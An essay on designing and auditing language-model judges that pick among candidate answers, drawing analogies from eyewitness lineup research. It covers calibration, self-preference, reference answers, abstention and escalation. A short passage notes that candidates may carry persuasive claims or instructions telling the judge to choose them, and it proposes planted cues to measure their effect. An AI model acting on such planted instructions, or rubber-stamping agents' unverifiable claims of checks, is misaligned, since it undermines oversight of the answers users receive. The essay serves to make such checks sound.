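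When three candidates reach the same conclusion by repeating one mistake, a judge may count them as three pieces of evidence. A developer can reduce this risk by grouping answers by conclusion and showing the judge one from each group. However, this hides how many answers agree, which is useful evidence on questions the generator usually gets right.

Coinciding errors also affect the planting calculation, because two unrelated planted answers don't influence the judge the way three matching generated answers do. To measure the effect of agreement, the developer can plant one wrong answer in some sets and two differently worded versions of it in others. If the judge picks the two versions, combined, more than twice as often as the single answer, agreement is influencing its choices, and the planted answers used to estimate false acceptances need to agree about as often as the generator's own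 mistakes do.

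## What the judge should know and do before it sees the candidates

Before a witness sees any faces, police can record the witness's description of the culprit and have the lineup run by an officer who doesn't know which member is the suspect. A developer can take similar precautions with a judge by having it solve the problem before it reads any candidates and by keeping anything that points to the expected winner out of the prompt. Solving first helps a great deal when the judge can answer the question, but it can do harm when the judge can't, and those questions are also the most likely to produce a set with no correct candidate.

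### Descriptions and blind administrators

The 1998 review by Wells and colleagues compares a lineup to an experiment. The police have a hypothesis, that the suspect is the culprit, and the witness's choice tests it. Experimenters who know the hoped-for result can unintentionally reveal it. An officer who knows who the suspect is can do the same, for example by leaning forward when the witness pauses at the suspect. The review therefore recommends blind administration, in which the person running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is. John Wixted and Gary Wells disagreed about sequential lineups but agree on this safeguard, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*.

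Wells and five other researchers updated the advice in 2020. They kept the four original recommendations, including blind administration, and added five. Forensic Magazine's *Improving Eyewitness Identification Key to Protecting Innocent People* reports that some of the additions concern the time before the lineup. One is that an officer should interview the witness soon after the crime and record their description of the culprit. The researchers also accept other ways to keep the administrator from influencing the witness, which helps small police forces where every officer knows the case.

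The evidence for blind administration is more direct than the evidence for recording a description. In laboratory experiments, administrators who knew which person was the suspect steered some witnesses towards him, mainly when the procedure already encouraged guessing. Blind administration is therefore especially relevant to target-absent lineups, where the culprit is not there to be recognised. The reasons for recording a description are mostly practical. Police need it to choose fillers, and it preserves what the witness remembered before the lineup could change that memory. However, describing a face may make people slightly worse at recognising it later.

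### Solving before reading the options

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested how much models rely on the options in multiple-choice questions. They gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks and varied whether the models reasoned before or after seeing the options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered the same questions in free text.

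Working out a nearly right answer and picking the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Lucky guesses didn't account for the gap between the two formats either. Some models could pick out right answers without seeing the question, and the best of them, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance. Part of the gap may come from stricter marking of free-text answers, since a program had to recognise each one as correct.

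A judge is supposed to get help from the candidates, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But some of that help depends on one of them being right. When Raman and colleagues replaced the right option with "none" on some questions, most models' accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points. DeepSeek R1 70B chose "none" for 58% of the questions with the right answer missing and 6% of those with it present. In the removal test's terms, it picked a candidate from 94% of target-present sets and 42% of target-absent ones, which gives a d' of 1.76 and a liberal criterion of −0.68.

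When reasoning models received only the options, without the question, they chose "none" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated the task as a trick question. A judge that treats an audit this way will do well on target-absent sets, but for a reason that may not apply in ordinary use.

Raman and colleagues recommend that the model first reason about the question without the options, then see them and reply with a single letter. This doesn't fully work for reasoning models, which always reason again before replying and can revise their answer to suit the options. A developer can deal with this by having the judge solve the problem in a separate run and storing the answer, much as an officer files the witness's description. If the judge later picks a candidate that contradicts its stored answer, the software can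 flag the case.

### When the judge cannot solve the problem

A witness has seen the culprit they describe, but a judge may never have had the right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a judge uses its own solution as a reference answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and experts marked 1,200 responses to these and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. The judges then had to pick the right response from pairs containing one right and one wrong response.

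The table gives their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions the judge had answered correctly** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| **Questions the judge had answered wrongly** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
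| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

These figures come from the paper's first version. The April 2026 revision gives slightly different figures, such as 0.86 and 0.16 for GPT-4o with its own answer, but the pattern is the same. Using its own answer helped each judge when that answer was right. When it was wrong, agreement fell for all five judges tested, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure that it fell for any particular judge.

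Every pair contained a right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would reject two wrong ones. That depends on how often the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose a judge accepts a candidate only if it matches the judge's own solution, and solves 30% of the questions on which every candidate is wrong. If its wrong solutions match one of the candidates half the time, it accepts a wrong answer on 35% of these questions (0.7 × 0.5). An equally accurate judge whose wrong solutions matched only 10% of the time would accept one on 7%. This is a good reason to choose a judge from a different model family than the generator. Neither judge should treat a mismatch as proof that a candidate is wrong, because its own solution is wrong on 70% of these questions.

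### Too generous or too strict

Language-model judges are often too generous when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this for open-ended answers in three languages. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and where people had marked the answers, the changes generally agreed with their marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings given without a reference cluster near the top of the scale, because most responses look good on their own.

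A judge can also be too strict. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked answers to numerical questions about research on solar cells. It agreed with the answer key 99.4% of the time when it could see the key and 84.9% when it couldn't. Without the key, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. If accepting a right answer is a hit, d' is about 1.73 and c is +0.36, which means the judge leaned toward rejecting answers. The questions asked for statistics about a body of research that the judge had no way to check.

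The 84.9% is only about five points higher than a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. The error rates imply that only about a fifth of the answers were right, so a judge that rejected them all would have agreed with the key about 80% of the time.

Whether a judge errs towards acceptance or rejection evidently depends on the model and the task. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without reference answers on a sample before relying on it without references. The comparison should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a prompt that corrects a generous judge would make a strict one worse.

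### When the reference is wrong

References can contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning. They also gave judges human-written references that they had edited to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with experts was 0.69 with a correct human reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. With a reference taken from another question, agreement was 0.50, about the same as with none, so an irrelevant reference does less harm than a plausible one that contains a mistake.

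The wrong references mostly made judges reject right answers. This could mislead an auditor who tests only target-absent sets, because a judge with a bad reference will reject most wrong candidates too and seem to be doing well. The judge fails on such a set when a candidate repeats the reference's mistake, which is most likely when the same model wrote both.

A correct but incomplete reference causes a milder version of the problem. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference left out an acceptable answer. A match with a reference is therefore much better evidence than a mismatch. The judge needs independent facts before rejecting a candidate that doesn't match.

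Judges may also disregard a reference that contradicts what they have learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for incorrect ones and found that scores became unreliable when the two conflicted. For a developer whose reference is right and whose judge is out of date, this is as serious as copying a bad reference. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) proposes a simple measure of copying, the reference-follow rate:

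RF = P(judge's label = supplied label, given that the supplied label is wrong).

If there are K possible labels, K − 1 are wrong, including the supplied one, so a judge that ignored the reference and picked a wrong label at random would score 1/(K − 1). The same measure would work for text. The auditor should also measure how often the judge follows a correct reference, since a judge that ignores every reference would have a low RF.

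*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that giving a judge a reference answer helps when that answer is the only acceptable one and harms when it is one of many. The evidence for the benefit is strong. On 500 pairs of answers, a reference raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers) from 0.645 to 0.919. The evidence for harm is weaker. Judges given a reference summary objected to more correct sentences in other summaries, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

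For essays and advice, writing a grading standard in advance is probably safer than writing a model answer. The standard might require advice on a tenancy dispute to identify the deadline for a reply and not to recommend withholding rent. If the judge writes the standard after reading six answers that all miss the deadline, it may leave the deadline out. No study seems to have tested this on sets with no acceptable answer.

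### Is the judge selecting or solving?

If a judge can solve the problem, it may not need the candidates at all. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this for questions about long videos. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered each multiple-choice question eight times. A second model, the verifier, watched the video again and chose among the eight answers. Researchers usually report how much such a system improves on a majority vote, but a verifier that simply answers the question well will also beat the vote. The study therefore ran each verifier without the candidates too and defined the

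Selection Increment = accuracy when choosing among candidates − accuracy when answering alone.

The results for one strong verifier, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, show why this matters.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier choosing among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79% | 88% | 87% |
| Video-Holmes | 59% | 59% | 62% |
| MLVU-Test | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| VRBench | 91% | 84% | 88% |

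On TempCompass, choosing among the eight candidate answers beat the vote by eight points, but Muse Spark did slightly better without seeing them, so generating them wasted computing time. On VRBench the vote was best, and on MLVU-Test the verifier's lead over the vote was too small to be statistically significant. Selection beat both alternatives only on Video-Holmes.

A verifier can have a large Selection Increment and still do worse than the vote, which needs no verifier. Phi-3.5-Vision, a much weaker model, answered 32.5% of the Video-Holmes questions correctly on its own and 51.8% with the candidates. That is a gain of 19.3 points, but it was still 7.1 points below the vote.

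Selection is worthwhile when it is more accurate than both the vote and the verifier working alone, by enough to justify the extra computing. A developer can measure all three accuracies on a graded sample. Even a strong solver may gain from candidates that contain evidence it missed. The case for selection is probably better for code or long proofs, where checking an answer can take much less work than producing one and a vote is impossible because no two answers are identical. The video study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it can't confirm this.

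The study contains some indirect evidence about sets without a correct answer. On Video-Holmes, all eight answers were wrong for about 21% of the questions. The verifier could name an option that none of the eight had chosen, but no verifier did this in more than about 13% of sets on any benchmark. The study counts these responses separately, because a verifier that names a new option is solving the question rather than selecting a candidate. Under that stricter count, and after correction for multiple tests, the study's strongest margin over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer significant. But when every candidate is wrong, the best outcome for a user is a correct answer from outside the set. A judge that solves the question first should therefore be free to return its own answer, or at least to report that it disagrees with every candidate.

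### Hiding who wrote the answer

Blind administration suggests removing the names of the models that wrote the candidates, in case the judge favours its own. Many studies have reported such self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues, for example, found that judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers. But a model's wrong answers are to questions it finds hard, and other models' wrong answers to those questions might fool it just as easily.

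Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. The difference is the part that could be due to self-preference:

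excess = P(votes for its own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer).

On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answer 65% of the time and for another model's wrong answer 42% of the time, a difference of 23 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was negative. Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and after correcting for it, about half the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. The remaining self-preference was often larger in bigger models. Most of the judges date from 2024, so current models need to be tested separately.

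Hiding authorship is easy and worth doing, but it can remove at most a judge's extra preference for its own wrong answers. A judge that would vote for another model's wrong answer 42% of the time still needs better evidence or the option to reject every candidate. Even with names removed, a judge may favour an answer because its writing style resembles the judge's own. Asking judges to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce the extra preference, and it seemed to increase it for some Qwen models.

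The prompt should also leave out earlier scores and vote counts. In the video study, Qwen3.5-27B verified its own eight answers and agreed with the most common one on 95% of TempCompass questions, which the study interprets as rubber-stamping. Some agreement is natural when the same model watches the same video, but a verifier that nearly always picks the most common answer adds little to the vote. Showing the judge one answer per conclusion, as described earlier, would hide the vote count.

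*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) suggests that it would be difficult to keep such information and correct for its influence, because the same cue can push different judges in opposite directions. It added citations to one of two answers, which made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose that answer. The model's accuracy fell from 59% to 47% when the worse answer had the citations and rose to 65% when the better one did. Eight newer models designed to return decisions in a fixed format became less likely to choose the answer with citations. For one of them, Jev 1.13, accuracy rose from 72% to 85% when the worse answer had the citations and fell to 42% when the better one did.

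### Work shown and work claimed

Many AI agents submit an account of their steps along with their answer, and a confident account could make a judge careless. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this with five models overseeing an assistant's restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke one. The overseer saw customer reviews, including one that revealed any broken requirement. Along with the reviews, it received anything from no account of the assistant's work to a detailed list of checks. The longest account specifically claimed that the assistant had verified the broken requirement.

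The overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account said. But the accounts also led them to reject more of the correct ones, on average 60% with the most detailed accounts compared with 39% with no account. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, which on this study's scale means a greater readiness to reject. d' hardly changed, but it is hard to estimate precisely when nearly every error is caught.

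The size of the effect depended on the model. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22% to 30%, a rise that could be due to chance. The false rejections happened partly because the reviews didn't state which restaurant they described. Labeling each review with its restaurant cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejections under the longest account from 96% to 65%. Even with the labels, false rejections rose in all three open-weight models as the accounts became more detailed, apparently because the overseers treated every claim they couldn't confirm as a fault.

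By the study's calculation, moving from no account to a detailed one is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work. The result may not hold for harder errors, since the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible. A confident account might well hide a subtle mistake in a proof, and this experiment couldn't have detected that.

Developers should keep the working that the judge has to check, such as the steps of a proof, because a wrong conclusion may be recognisable only from those steps. Statements such as "I have verified each requirement" give the judge nothing to check. Before the judge sees an answer, a program can remove any separate summary of the agent's process and keep the derivation, code and sources, each labelled with the claim it supports.

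### An administrator's influence and a prompt's

An administrator can influence a witness through tone of voice or a pause, often without either of them noticing, and can react to the witness's hesitation. The software that runs a judge does neither. Everything that reaches the judge is in its input, so a developer can read it, remove part of it and run the same case again.

But a candidate answer, unlike a lineup member, can contain text that might persuade the judge, such as an appeal to authority, a claim that the answer is correct or even an instruction to choose it. Keeping the developer's expectations out of the prompt doesn't remove this text, and in an essay the persuasive parts may be impossible to separate from the substance.

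An auditor can still measure how much such cues matter. In each graded set, the auditor adds a cue, such as a high earlier score or a claim of verification, to one randomly chosen candidate and compares the judge's choices with and without it. Target-absent sets are especially useful. If a judge with a reject option rejects all six wrong answers in repeated runs, but accepts one of them when a high score is added to it, the score alone caused the false acceptance.

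## Deciding when to accept, reject or escalate a choice

After a judge picks an answer, the developer still has to decide whether to return it to the user. The judge's error rates alone aren't enough to decide this, because even a good judge's picks will often be wrong if most sets of candidate answers contain no correct one.

### How the mix of questions changes the value of a pick

Let a be the share of sets with no correct answer. From the other sets, the judge picks the correct answer with probability h and a wrong one with probability w. From sets with no correct answer, it picks something with probability f. The chance that a pick is right is then

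P(right | pick) = (1 − a)h / [(1 − a)(h + w) + af].

If 40% of sets lack a correct answer, the invented judge from the removal test picks an answer from 78% of all sets before the change to its prompt, and the correct answer from 48%, so about 62% of its picks are right (0.48/0.78). After the change, it picks an answer from 53% of all sets and the correct answer from 42%, so about 79% of its picks are right (0.42/0.53). The table also shows an easier and a harder mix of sets.

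| Sets with no correct answer | Picks that are right, before | Picks that are right, after | Rejections that are right, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 91% | 26% |
| 40% | 62% | 79% | 68% |
| 80% | 24% | 45% | 93% |

The change improves the judge's picks on every mix, but its picks on the hardest mix are still right much less often than the old judge's picks on the easiest. Rejections, by contrast, are more reliable when more sets lack a correct answer. When only 10% of sets lack one, about three-quarters of the judge's rejections discard a set that contains a correct answer, so a rejection there is a reason to check the set again.

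A developer can estimate a, the share of live sets with no correct answer, by grading a sample of them. Calculating it from how often the judge picks any answer takes less work but is rougher. After the change, the judge picks from 75% of target-present sets and 20% of target-absent ones. If it picks from 53% of live sets, then a = (0.75 − 0.53)/(0.75 − 0.20) = 0.40. This calculation works only if the judge picks from each type of set as often in live use as it did in the test.

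### The Houston field study

Wixted and Mickes know of only one estimate of how many real police lineups lack the culprit, the Houston figure of 65% given earlier.

The 348 witnesses in that study had seen robberies, mostly involving a weapon, and most who picked someone picked a person of another race. The suspects and fillers were strangers to them. The fillers fitted the witness's description of the culprit, the officer running the lineup didn't know who the suspect was, and the instructions warned that the culprit might be absent. Some witnesses saw the faces together, and others saw every face one at a time, even if they had already picked someone. Witnesses immediately rated any pick as "positive", "strong tentative" or "weak tentative", which the table shows as high, medium and low confidence.

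| Confidence | Together: suspect / filler | One at a time: suspect / filler |
|---|---|---|
| High | 49 / 9 | 22 / 8 |
| Medium | 13 / 15 | 15 / 18 |
| Low | 6 / 24 | 9 / 30 |
| Picked nobody | 71 | 59 |

Only picks of fillers are known to be errors. Across both formats, the suspect received 81% of high-confidence picks, 46% of medium-confidence picks and 22% of low-confidence picks. Picking at random from six people would select the suspect 17% of the time, so the least confident witnesses did little better than guessing.

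The researchers estimated how many suspects were guilty by fitting a signal detection model. In this model, a guilty suspect matches the witness's memory better than the fillers do, and an innocent suspect matches no better than a filler. Guilty suspects should therefore attract extra picks, especially confident ones, and the size of that excess helps to show how many suspects were guilty. The best-fitting estimate was that 35% of suspects were guilty.

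Wixted and Mickes checked this method on Ayala and colleagues' online experiment, where the true share was known. They pooled the lineups with and without the culprit, as in police data, and fitted the model again. The estimated share was 45% for the simultaneous lineups (true share 50%) and 60% for the sequential ones (true share 61%).

The model also estimated d' at 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones, a statistically significant difference. The witnesses' criteria were nearly the same in both formats, so showing the faces one at a time gave innocent suspects no extra protection. The raw counts are less decisive, because witnesses picked the suspect from 36% of simultaneous lineups and 29% of sequential ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The Houston results are only modest evidence for the simultaneous format, since Kaesler and colleagues found no clear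 difference across nearly 11,000 witnesses. Yet in a recent survey published by the National Institute of Justice, 61% of US police agencies reported showing photographs sequentially, and 24% reported showing them together.

### What a witness's first statement of confidence is worth

If half of all lineups contained the culprit, about 97% of high-confidence identifications of a suspect would be right in both the Houston study and the online experiment. The Houston figure is an estimate from the model. The online data are detailed enough to recalculate accuracy for other shares of lineups containing the culprit. The results shown here are for witnesses who saw the faces together.

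| Confidence (0–100) | Culprit in 50% of lineups | In 35% | In 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (90–100) | 98% | 96% | 84% |
| Medium (70–80) | 92% | 85% | 55% |
| Low (0–60) | 80% | 68% | 31% |

Under the 2020 recommendations, police should have evidence against someone before putting them in a lineup, and the right-hand column shows why. If officers act on hunches and only one suspect in ten is guilty, an identification made with medium confidence is correct only slightly more than half the time. The nearest equivalent for a developer is to check whether the generator can usually answer a type of question before using a judge to choose among its answers.

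These accuracy figures are too high for a model judge because they leave out filler picks. When all the candidates are generated answers, every wrong pick counts as an error, and the figures in the 50% column fall to 86%, 57% and 33%.

High confidence is this informative only under what researchers call "pristine" conditions. The lineup has one suspect among at least five similar fillers, the administrator doesn't know who the suspect is, the witness hears the warning, and nobody has tested the witness's memory of this suspect before. In a suggestive showup, which has no fillers, high-confidence identifications are right only about 80% of the time. But John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that low-confidence identifications are prone to error however the police run the procedure, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Justice Department Turns to Psychological Science to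 Improve Eyewitness Testimony*.

Newer work suggests judging an identification by its speed as well as its confidence. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) report a laboratory experiment with 229 people in which identifications in live showups were more likely to be correct when they were both confident and fast.

### The critics' objections

Several critics argue that high confidence is less reliable when the witness had a poor view. Giacona and colleagues reanalysed the Houston data and found that high-confidence witnesses picked the suspect 87% of the time when the view was good, but only 71% when it was poor. Wixted and Mickes reply that courts need to know how often an identified suspect is guilty. They found online viewing conditions that produced nearly the same two percentages, and in those conditions the identified suspect was the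 culprit 98% and 96% of the time.

That is a good answer for courts, which can ignore picks of fillers. The critics' measure counts those picks as errors, so it is more relevant to a language-model judge choosing among generated answers. A developer should expect the judge's confident picks to be wrong more often on hard questions, even if confident witnesses remain largely accurate when they identify suspects.

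Lockamyeir and colleagues simulated a viewing distance of 20 metres, at which people could hardly recognise the culprit. Only 63% of high-confidence identifications of a suspect were right, but there were just 19 of these among 1,194 participants, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Wixted and Mickes emphasise how rarely people claimed high confidence under these conditions. Each developer has to measure whether a model judge also reports high confidence so rarely when a task is too hard for it.

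Another objection is that the Houston lineups may have been unfair to innocent suspects, for example because a witness had already seen the suspect's photograph on social media. Forty-eight people who read only the witnesses' descriptions did no better than chance at picking out the suspects, and the model fit no better when it allowed innocent suspects to match memory more closely than fillers. These checks make a large bias less likely. But people who read only a description can't detect a bias caused by the witness seeing a photograph, so the evidence against that possibility depends on the model. Wixted and Mickes accept that confidence is unreliable when something has contaminated the witness's memory before the lineup, or when police chose the suspect for resembling a published photograph.

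### Why police should test a witness only once

In *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, Wixted, Wells and colleagues (2021) point out that many witnesses who confidently identified a defendant in court had been unsure at the first test or had not identified him at all. A lineup leaves the witness with a memory of everyone in it. When the suspect appears again, he looks familiar, and the witness can easily mistake that familiarity for a memory of the crime. Wixted told Medical Xpress (2021) that nothing can undo this contamination.

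The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes the case of a man named Flores. A witness rejected a lineup that included him, but by the trial she was certain he was the man she had seen. The jury convicted him, and he was on death row when the article appeared. Wixted argues that her initial description and her rejection of the lineup were evidence of his innocence.

*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* reviews a laboratory experiment by Hinz and Pezdek in which people who had seen an innocent suspect in one target-absent lineup were more likely to pick him from a later lineup. In another experiment, mistakes often carried over from the first lineup to the second when the suspect was the only person who appeared in both.

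### Why running the same judge again is not confirmation

With a model judge, the developer can avoid this contamination by asking again in a fresh session. In the same conversation, the earlier choice is still in the judge's input and may influence the new one.

But fresh sessions with one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. A single run agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs. Combining five runs, each with different examples of human preferences in the prompt, raised agreement only to 78.5%. If the runs' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have agreed with people on about 92% of pairs. People disagree with one another about some pairs, so no judge could have gained that much, but the runs evidently shared most of their mistakes.

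Disagreement between runs is more useful than agreement. If a judge picks different answers across runs, its choice is uncertain, which is a good reason to seek a stronger check. Even when runs agree, confirming the choice requires new evidence, such as the results of running the code, searching for sources, or asking a person or a model from another family.

Rerunning a judge until it accepts an answer makes a wrong acceptance more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts an answer from 20% of target-absent sets, and its errors are independent between runs, five attempts give it a 67% chance of accepting an answer from such a set. The software should therefore keep the judge's first response and record every later one.

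### Abstaining when the score is low

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow proposed that a machine reading printed characters should refuse to choose when no reading is probable enough. A system that generates answers can likewise reject all its candidates when the best one's score is too low.

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Mirror-Verifier to write critiques of mathematical solutions. Another model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution. Each critique ends in "true" or "false", and a solution's score is the share of its critiques that end in "true". The system then chooses a final answer by a vote in which higher-scoring solutions count for more. If the solutions that reached the winning answer have an average score below 0.20, the system returns no answer.

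A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. The table shows the average score multiplied by 100. The left-hand scores are calculated from the system's accuracy when it had to answer every problem.

| Solver and problems | Always answers | Abstains below 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 68 | 72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | −53 | −13 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 78 | 78 |
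| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | −50 | −27 |

Abstaining helped most on the much harder AIME competition problems, but scores there stayed below zero, so both systems would have scored higher by answering nothing. A threshold of 0.20 was about right for MATH-500 but far too low for AIME. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and current models are much stronger than these solvers, but newer models will face the same difficulty on questions they find hard.

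Mirror-Verifier can reject a set in which every answer is wrong, and such sets count towards its score. But there is no guarantee of how often it will reject them, and the results combine sets that contained a right answer with sets that didn't.

### What a guarantee of human agreement covers

Other methods do guarantee a maximum error rate, by calibrating the threshold on labelled examples. The developer tries a threshold, counts the mistakes among the verdicts that pass it, and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate. For example, if 29 verdicts pass and all are correct, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 10%, because a judge with a 10% error rate would get 29 in a row right less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047).

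Jung and colleagues use this approach for choices between two answers. The developer sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method guarantees that the accepted choices will meet it with a stated probability, which was 90% in their main experiments. A small model judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

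On real chatbot conversations with a target of 85%, the system judged 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of the pairs judged. Accepting GPT-4's choice whenever it reported at least 85% confidence covered 95% of pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of the splits, which suggests that a model's stated confidence cannot replace calibration.

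The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the pairs the system will judge. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of models and tested on answers from another, they still met the target more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover such changes, and this experiment tested only one kind.

The guarantee doesn't protect users from sets with no correct answer. If both answers are wrong, people may still prefer one, and a judge that picks the same one counts as successful. *SCOPE* (2026) judges each pair in both orders and similarly limits the error rate among the comparisons it accepts. It has the same limitation, since a choice between two answers can match the preference even when neither answer is acceptable.

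### Judging, searching or abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to what is needed, because its judge decides whether a single answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is confident enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and flags the case for a person.

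Web search let the system accept many more of the judge's verdicts. With a permitted error rate of 20%, it could accept Qwen3-8B's verdicts on only 7% of the answers to one set of search-engine questions when the judge worked from memory, but on 82% when it searched the web. When the permitted error rate was 5%, the same system accepted verdicts on only 12% of answers to trivia questions and almost none on the three other benchmarks.

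The guarantee again assumes that calibration and live examples come from the same distribution. It also requires thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method uses the calibration data to choose the best pair. Badshah and colleagues offer a more conservative version that corrects for this choice. In their tests, average error rates stayed within the limit even without the correction, including when they repeated the web searches three months later. Another model assigned most of their labels by comparing answers with a reference, so any mistakes it made affect what counts as an error.

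The limit's main weakness for sets with no correct answer is that it covers verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect" together. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 verdicts, made up of 800 "incorrect" verdicts with 20 mistakes and 200 "correct" verdicts with 80 mistakes. It would meet a 10% limit on overall errors, yet 40% of the answers it approved would be wrong. A developer who wants to return approved answers should calibrate on the "correct" verdicts alone.

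The system also judges one answer at a time, so its limit doesn't apply to the best of several. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) train a small verifier that uses all the candidates together to estimate the chance that each is right. They check these estimates on the winners, which are the answers a user would receive. If the winners' scores are well calibrated, they account for how often a set has no correct answer, at least in the test data. However, their method for stopping generation early still returns the highest-scoring answer if none reaches the threshold. A developer could change it to return nothing in that case, but Kim and colleagues offer no formal limit on the error rate.

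### Why a threshold set on easy questions fails on hard ones

All these limits apply to average error rates over a mix of questions. Suppose a system accepts 900 answers to easy questions, of which 4% are wrong, and 100 answers to hard questions, of which half are wrong. Its overall error rate is 8.6%, which is within a limit of 10%, but someone who receives an answer to a hard question still has an even chance of getting a wrong one. If hard questions later make up half of the accepted answers, the overall error rate will rise to 27% even if the judge doesn't change.

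A pick with a given score is less likely to be correct on a hard question than on an easy one. More of the candidate sets lack a correct answer, which lowers the chance that any given pick is right, as the first table in this section shows. Mistakes may also be harder for the judge to detect, which would raise the scores of wrong answers.

The developer should therefore calibrate the acceptance threshold separately for groups of questions with similar difficulty. Questions can be grouped by subject, length, or how much the generator's answers disagree, but not by using the correct answers, which aren't known in live use. Each group needs its own set of winning answers that have been graded for correctness. These winners should be chosen from the same number of candidates as in live use, because the threshold should rise with that number. If a group has too few graded examples to support a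 threshold, its answers should go to a stronger check.

Even a well-calibrated confidence threshold will miss some errors. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes cases in which the evidence both supports and contradicts a crucial part of a claim, yet the judge confidently picks a side. Because the judge's confidence doesn't reveal the conflict, the software needs a separate rule, such as sending an answer to a person whenever its sources disagree on a point it depends on.

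### A rule for accepting, regenerating and escalating

The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost L, and no answer be worth 0. If a pick is right with probability p, returning it is worth p − L(1 − p) on average. Suppose a stronger check costs k and never makes a mistake, so that the system returns the answer if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Sending the pick to that check is worth p − k. It follows that the system should

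- accept the pick if p is above 1 − k/L;
- send it to the check if p is between k and 1 − k/L;
- discard it if p is below k.

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good (L = 3), and the penalty for a check is 0.3, the boundary for accepting is 90% and the boundary for rejecting is 30%.

| What the judge does | Chance that the pick is right | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an answer | Above 90% | Return it |
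| Picks an answer | 30% to 90% | Send it to a person or stronger check |
| Picks an answer | Below 30% | Discard it and treat the set as rejected |
| Gives different verdicts in repeated runs | Uncertain | Send the leading answer to a person or stronger check |
| Rejects every answer | – | Regenerate if another round is worth its cost; otherwise send the question to a person or return nothing |

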